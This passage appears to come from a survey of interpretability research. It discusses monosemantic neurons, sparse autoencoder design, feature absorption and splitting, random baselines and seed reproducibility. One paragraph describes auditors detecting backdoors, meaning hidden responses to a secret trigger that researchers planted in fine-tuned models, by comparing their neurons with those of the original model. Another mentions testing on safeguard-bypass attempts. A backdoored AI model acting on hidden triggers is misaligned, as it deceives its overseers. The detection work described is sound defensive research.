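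The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise by 0.058 nats, lowering the typical probability of the right token by about 6%.

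They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were truly polysemantic.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A language model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
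- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these values in place of a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it checks both the strength of the activation and its effect on the model. Random text is easy to reject, so a neuron labelled "Colorado" could do well in the first test even if it responded to the whole American West. Only passages about Utah or Wyoming would show that the label is too narrow.

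### What a neuron adds

A neuron's label usually describes the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead described what each neuron contributes to the output. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector wᵢ, so they translated these vectors into words. They tested the translations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

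One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates didn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The neurons' output vectors also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If a vector's meaning changed from layer to layer, researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

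This evidence supports labelling neurons by their effect on the model's output, but not by what the input is about. Someone who sees the "John" neuron active can expect the model to be more likely to output "John", but can't tell from that whether the text is about passwords or the Bible.

A fixed vector may also not have a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. These results show that later layers can respond in qualitatively different ways to small and large amounts of the same vector, but they aren't evidence that ordinary neurons behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors for this purpose.

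### Neurons as detectors and controls

A readable neuron should be useful without further training. To test this, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promoted.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected, because a linear probe on the same layer can put all its weight on one neuron or combine several, so with enough suitable examples it should do at least as well as the best neuron. But the neurons need no labels, which matters when nobody has collected examples of the behaviour.

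To steer the model, the researchers added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This result fits their description of a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. It is weaker evidence that the neuron normally controls the behaviour, because many vectors might have the same effect if added strongly enough.

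### What counts as one job?

The estimate of 90% depends on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: the inputs that activate it are coherent, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller components. The "John" neuron fails the criterion of coherent inputs but seems to play one causal role. A neuron for all cars has a short description, but a larger network might split it.

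Cammarata accepts that the number depends on such choices and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. That is reasonable in the argument over superposition, which predicts that unrelated things will share neurons. But someone who wants to read a neuron needs to know which thing it is responding to. A person who knows how the neuron developed can understand the step from "iy" to "do it yourself", but can't tell from its activation alone which of the two is in the text.

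Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles qualify in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may differ, so a label has to specify the sign.

Researchers must also choose how many weak activations to include. In Cammarata's examples, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, which is a good reason to concentrate on these ranges. It also means that a label may not describe much of what a neuron does the rest of the time,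 when its activation is moderate.

Untrained networks provide a useful check on neuron labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using the usual statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A convincing description of a neuron is therefore better evidence if the same procedure doesn't produce equally convincing descriptions for random directions or an untrained network.

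### Other models and other texts

The result for weak activations came from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and left out part of it. Besides the experts it selects for each token, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues didn't remove any of that expert's activations. In a November 2026 reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under the original rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs to keep 12% to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

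The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number still rose:

| Family of models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
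| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These models are not mixtures of experts, and they need a much larger share of their neurons than the 7.8% in the original result. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because the test measures how many neurons matter for a token, not whether each neuron has a single function. The group behind the reply planned a separate labelling study to check that estimate.

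The experts in a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The model sends each expert only some of the tokens, and this sorting can make the expert's neurons seem specialised. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a simple clustering program instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

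The choice of texts matters too, as it did for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what the texts in Goodfire's experiments contained. The author suggests testing neuron descriptions on material such as gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions based on ordinary text could be accurate for that kind of text but fail in the unusual situations that matter most for safety.

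### From neurons to behaviour

If Gemma 3's largest model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, nobody can explain its predictions by reading the neurons' labels one by one. Particular behaviours may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. When the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented the separate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

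Facts are spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore understand the neurons involved, though removing or editing just one would rarely be enough to change the model's answer.

Even with perfect labels, it can be hard to tell which neurons affect one another. The 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B all write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors have to overlap. Two random vectors of this length typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other neurons are active at equal strength, their overlaps add up to noise of about 0.16 times the signal from the neuron being read. With 10,000 others, the noise would be about 1.6 times the signal. Real output vectors are not random, but the example shows why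 superposition makes neurons harder to read when many are active.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because of the harm this noise does. The stream also needs compression much more. This would reconcile the toy models with the studies of late 2026, but it is an argument about what networks at or near full capacity should do, not a measurement of the neurons.

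In August 2026, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson still treated neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also described a problem that would remain even if researchers found perfect units. Because units communicate through the crowded residual stream, two of them can appear to have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful to the model. Someone who reads the weights like a wiring diagram could mistake this interference for part of a mechanism.

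A good practical test, proposed by testingthewaters, is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Many neuron labels would probably fail, since labelling a neuron "Colorado" because it responds to texts about Colorado adds nothing to what the reader can see in the prompt. Shone and Dunlap come closer to passing with models that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as backdoors (responses to a secret trigger). They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. This method requires access to the original model, and they tested it on behaviours that researchers had planted.

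## What do sparse autoencoders find?

Reading individual neurons works only for concepts that line up with neurons. A probe can also find concepts that lie along other directions, as many would under superposition, but only if somebody has thought of them and labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once, without labels, on the assumption that a few of them are enough to describe any one activation.

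### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the activation x that it rewrites. In a typical set-up, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers in the language model Gemma-2-2B. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

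z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction, a vector as long as the activation. Training adjusts the encoder weights W, the directions and the offsets b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, puts a price on strength, so most features end up at exactly 0 for any given activation. Training also has to limit the length of the directions. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction, halve every strength, and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

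The penalty makes the strengths come out too low. If an activation consists of one direction of length 1 at strength 2, the loss for an estimated strength z is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. The TopK variant avoids this. In the version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes, it keeps the k largest encoder outputs, sets the rest to 0, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Researchers have to choose k in advance. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged.

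### Three concepts in two numbers

Suppose that a layer has only two units but stores three concepts, in directions 120 degrees apart:

law = (1, 0), sport = (−0.5, 0.87), music = (−0.5, −0.87)

Only one concept is present at a time. The first unit is −1 for both sport and music at strength 2, so its value doesn't show which one is present.

An SAE with three features can use these same directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all offsets at 0. When sport has strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The encoder's weighted sums are −1 for law, 2 for sport and −1 for music. ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns 2 times the sport direction, which is the original activation.

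Accurate reconstruction alone wouldn't lead to this dictionary, because four features that point right, left, up and down can also rebuild every activation exactly. But they need two features for sport, at strengths of 1 and 1.73, which add up to 2.73 instead of 2 and make the L1 penalty 37% higher. Unlike the VAE's round prior, the L1 penalty therefore favors the concept directions over other axes.

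As with the pentagon of five concepts, this works less well when concepts occur together. If law and sport are both present at strength 2, the right features are active, but at half strength. If all three concepts are equally strong, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

Larger dictionaries are harder to recover. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK closely matched only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts in real text are, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. All four explained about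 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

### How a feature gets its name

Two studies from Anthropic made SAEs popular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to the small one-layer transformer whose neurons had scored poorly for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues credit this study and another from the same period with finding features for DNA sequences and legal terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) lists features from this line of research that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. These results showed that SAEs can find readable features even in large models, though striking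 examples don't show how closely a typical feature matches its name.

An SAE itself produces only a numbered list of directions. Researchers name these as they name neurons, from the passages that activate them most. With tens of thousands of features, they leave this to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
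2. A separate copy received the description and 100 other passages. Half of them activated the feature at various strengths, and half were random passages that did not.
3. This copy guessed which passages activated the feature. The share of correct guesses was the description's score.

The resulting name is a hypothesis. As with neurons, a name that is too narrow or too broad can still score well when tested against random passages. The passages that activate the feature most strongly also can't show which examples of the concept it misses.

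The procedure also doesn't test what the feature does in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's next-token scores changed. Few features had the same kind of effect every time. For features linked to facts, such as the country a city is in, the effects often varied in only a few ways. For features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, the effects were mostly scattered. This makes sense because a feature that helps with copying should favour a different word in each prompt. Such a feature can be accurately named and important to the model's predictions but still be a poor tool for steering.

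### One concept, several features

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Suppose a small dictionary has room for only one mathematics feature. Activations on algebra and geometry texts share that feature's direction but also differ from each other, and the small dictionary leaves those differences as reconstruction error. A larger dictionary can replace the feature with one for algebra and one for geometry. This reduces the error while still using only one feature per text, but anyone looking for "mathematics" now has to find both features.

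In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct value is always known. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In one SAE, one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a probe on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.) Splitting was more frequent in sparser SAEs.

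A split into capitals and lowercase letters is harmless, since a reader can check both features. Other concepts are spread across many more features. Hoang and colleagues searched for the features that control which country the model assigns to a city, and selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE. Many of these probably stand for particular places, so the numbers don't measure splitting alone, but nobody could read a city's country from one feature.

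### A feature that stays silent

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that "starts with S" has direction s and "short" has direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. For most words that begin with S, the activation contains s but not t. For the word "short", it is s + t. Two dictionaries can rebuild it exactly:

| Dictionary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Strengths on "short" | Total strength |
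|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | t | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | s | (s + t)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two dictionaries represent other words starting with S identically. On "short", the absorbed dictionary activates only one feature and has a lower L1 penalty. Training therefore favours the absorbed dictionary, in which the feature for "short" already includes the S direction, so the "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word.

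Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept always comes with another, more general one. They also observed absorption in a small experiment with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general direction and still recovered the two unrelated ones.

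The "short" example comes from a real SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as close to the S direction as feature 6510's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of S to the reconstruction. When the model had to name the word's first letter, deleting feature 1085 did far more damage than deleting any other feature. With the S direction removed from feature 1085, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the letter from a feature that anyone would label "short".

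Chanin and colleagues calculated an absorption rate from the words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They counted a word as a case of absorption if all the letter's own features were inactive and a single other feature, partly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the letter's own feature is only weakly active.

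An inactive feature is poor evidence that the concept is absent. A "deception" feature could activate on many kinds of deception but not on one that has its own feature. Reading the passages that activate it most would not reveal this exception.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, whose name comes from Russian nesting dolls, try to remove the incentive for absorption. They train several dictionaries of increasing size, each containing the previous one. *HiPACE* (2026) gives the loss as

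loss = β₁‖x − x̂⁽¹⁾‖² + β₂‖x − x̂⁽²⁾‖² + …

where x̂⁽ʲ⁾ is the reconstruction that uses only the features in dictionary j, and βⱼ is its weight.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" feature. If the feature is active on "short", this dictionary misses only t and its squared error is 1, but if the feature is inactive, the dictionary misses s + t and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty, absorption still reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, but it now also increases the reconstruction loss by β₁. Unless the sparsity penalty is very heavy, the total loss is lower when the "starts with S" feature stays active and leaves only t to a later feature. *HiPACE* points out that such arguments also assume that the first feature lines up with the general concept. Otherwise, a one-feature dictionary might learn a blend of the general concept and its most common special cases.

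In a toy test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE absorbed the general concept, but the Matryoshka version did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also show much less absorption and splitting than other designs on Gemma-2-2B, with competitive reconstruction, though they take more compute to train.

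Matryoshka SAEs also tend to lead on two benchmarks that test whether deleting features removes a chosen concept. This is weaker evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that both benchmarks fail basic checks. On synthetic data, one ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and scores on the other, at its standard setting, barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. Less absorption doesn't guarantee better recovery either. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data that included general and specific concepts, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest feature was 0.31 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.64 for a TopK SAE, where 1 would be a perfect match.

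### The shape of a concept

Every SAE also has a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts. A ReLU feature is active wherever its weighted sum is above 0, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU features can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else.

Suppose a layer stores an object's size along one direction, with 1 for small, 2 for medium and 3 for large. A boundary at 2.5 isolates "large", but no single boundary isolates "medium", because a feature that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3. The SAE may learn one feature for "medium or large" and another for "large". To identify "medium", a reader then has to notice that the first is active without the second.

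TopK keeps only the k most active features for each input, so whether one feature is active depends on the others. The region where a feature is active is made up of pyramids, which suits concepts that lie at different angles. But a fixed k is appropriate only if every concept needs the same number of dimensions, and real concepts seem to differ. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that some models store truth along a single line and the days of the week around a circle in a plane.

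An SAE could cut such a circle into seven arcs, with a feature for each day. Each feature would have an accurate name, but the dictionary would not show that the seven belong together or that Monday follows Sunday. Hoang and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs sometimes tile a curved shape this way and sometimes use a group of features that spans the whole shape. Apparent splitting may therefore reflect a single concept with a curved shape.

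Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that allows for curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and they report that it found concepts the other designs missed. They don't expect any one design to suit every model, and they compare the problem to the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because in both cases the method's assumptions have to match the data. But people use SAEs to find out how a model stores its concepts, and choosing the right design already requires some of that knowledge.

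### Features from networks that learned nothing

A high interpretability score does not by itself show that an SAE feature reflects something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions. In the larger models, features from the random versions often scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred.

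A random network turns the same word into similar activations wherever the word occurs, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and such a feature is easy to describe. More generally, suppose that the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying x by any matrix M gives Mx = (MD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse strengths z the same. An SAE can therefore recover structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs look sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

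Their result shows that a high average description score doesn't establish that the network learned the concepts described. Features from trained networks could still be better than those from random ones. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to, and found a difference that the description scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random models most stayed tied to one or a few.

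Bricken and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023 with their one-layer model. The random version gave many single-token features, and the researchers couldn't interpret the rest. The description scores did separate the trained model from the random one, and Heap and colleagues likewise found a wider gap in their smallest models. They also cite a study of chess, where the true state of the board is known. In that study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

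Other researchers replied that part of the result comes from how the descriptions are produced and scored. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributes this view to Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, among others, while accepting that the result is valid. Their explanation fits the finding about single tokens, since a test that gives high scores to easily described features will favour a network that produces mostly such features.

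### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version had random directions that training could not change. Another had directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

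| SAE | Variance explained | Concept read from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle column gives the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most useful feature, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's answers without altering related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language.

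The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, but it compares the SAEs with whichever baseline did best on each measure. No single baseline matched them on every measure. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in about two-thirds of the comparisons on each of the other two measures.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. The second version keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). This still allows

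d = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × any direction at right angles to it

and so a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training chooses. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still align these features with concepts quite strongly.

Both versions with restricted directions also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Descriptions are based on when a feature is active, not on where its direction points, so it isn't surprising that the second version's descriptions scored 0.88, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

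Still, the small gaps are a serious problem for anyone who relies on these scores. With 73,728 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance, which helps explain why even a random encoder gives fairly good readings from one feature. Chanin's audit found a related weakness on synthetic data. Classifiers that used 16 features were over 99% accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the average match between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

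Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training partly random versions alongside any new SAE and reporting how much better the new SAE scores on each measure.

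## Would a second sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Another check on an SAE is to train it twice with different random seeds. If it finds the concepts the network uses, both runs should produce the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the features appeared in both. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

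### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 17 in one SAE may correspond to feature 4,052 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them in four steps:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second.
2. The Hungarian algorithm gave each feature a different partner, making the total similarity as large as possible.
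3. They repeated both steps with the encoder weights.
4. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

The pairing method matters less than the threshold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got nearly the same matches in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by taking each feature's nearest neighbour. Two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows matched features to point up to 46 degrees apart.

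A cut-off also hides how close pairs came to passing it. With a threshold of 0.7, the shared fraction would be 0% if every pair had a similarity of 0.69, and 100% if every pair had a similarity of 0.71. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the features, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. Reconstruction was already close to that of the fully trained SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that another SAE would find the same features.

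An average avoids the cut-off. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, applied the mean correlation coefficient to pairs of dictionaries, using the similarity of matched directions. The results of the three seed studies look less contradictory when the measures stand beside them:

| Study | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
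|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share above 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Share above 0.7 in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of reappearing above 0.7, decoder only | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder similarity | 0.80 |

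If two-thirds of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.5, the average would be 0.80 and 67% would pass the threshold. The smaller dictionaries probably also increased the overlap, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as dictionaries grew. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

Results differ on which SAE design finds the same features more consistently across training runs. Song and colleagues got their best consistency scores from TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs.

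### Which features come back

Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs. About 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people could easily interpret.

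Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The features that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words or punctuation. Deleting these unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many.

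The unstable directions changed individually from run to run, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space each time. This could happen if one run found the aligned code for colour and size and another found the rotated code, because the two codes use different axes within the same plane.

This is reassuring for describing most of what a network does, but less so for finding a rare concept. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the average similarity between matched features was 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. Matched features with low similarity usually had different meanings too. A language model compared their descriptions and rated their agreement at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar directions and 1.7 for the least similar.

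### The search for canonical units

Changing the dictionary size also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size would give canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of atomic (indivisible) features.

The researchers tested completeness by moving features from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. The researchers treated a feature as having no close counterpart if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below a threshold. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on how well each threshold predicted the effect of adding a feature. Of the 1,536 features in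 one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding features like this usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

To test whether features can be broken into smaller ones, a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

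Many features of the large SAE are therefore at least partly combinations. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiment also doesn't show that the language model itself builds "Einstein" from these parts.

### Why sparsity does not settle the matter

Large dictionaries have an incentive to combine concepts. Suppose that "red" and "square" have directions r and s, which have length 1 and are at right angles, and that both are active at strength 1. The activation is r + s, and an SAE can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

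| Features | Strengths | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| r and s | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (r + s)/√2, or "red square" | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The penalty prefers the combined feature. The arithmetic is the same as for absorption, but here neither concept implies the other.

Leask and colleagues extend the example to three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can reconstruct every coloured shape by representing colours and shapes separately. An SAE with nine can give each combination its own feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, separate features would need 200 dictionary entries, while combinations would need 10,000. Dictionary size can therefore determine whether a reader finds "red" or "red square" in the same network.

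The usual matching threshold can count "red" in one SAE and "red square" in another as the same feature. Their directions, r and (r + s)/√2, have a similarity of 0.707, which is just enough to pass if their encoder weights are equally similar.

### When only one dictionary fits

Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before anyone applied SAEs to language models. For the solution to be unique, the data have to determine the dictionary, and the dictionary has to determine which features are active.

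The nine combined features can fail the second part. Take a picture with a red square and a blue circle, and let b and c be the directions for "blue" and "circle". Then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (r + c) + (b + s)

The features "red square" and "blue circle" together give the same activation as "red circle" and "blue square", with the same penalty and number of active features. Separate features for colours and shapes give only one way to represent that activation, but they don't record which colour belongs to which shape.

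The restricted isometry condition rules out these ambiguities. If D is the matrix of feature directions and z the list of strengths, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with few enough nonzero entries. With a small δ, any small group of directions must be nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose that two codes, z and z′, each have at most k active features and give the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D(z − z′) = 0. If the condition holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, the left-hand inequality forces z = z′. In the example with the red square, the difference between the codes is not zero but D turns it into zero, so the condition fails.

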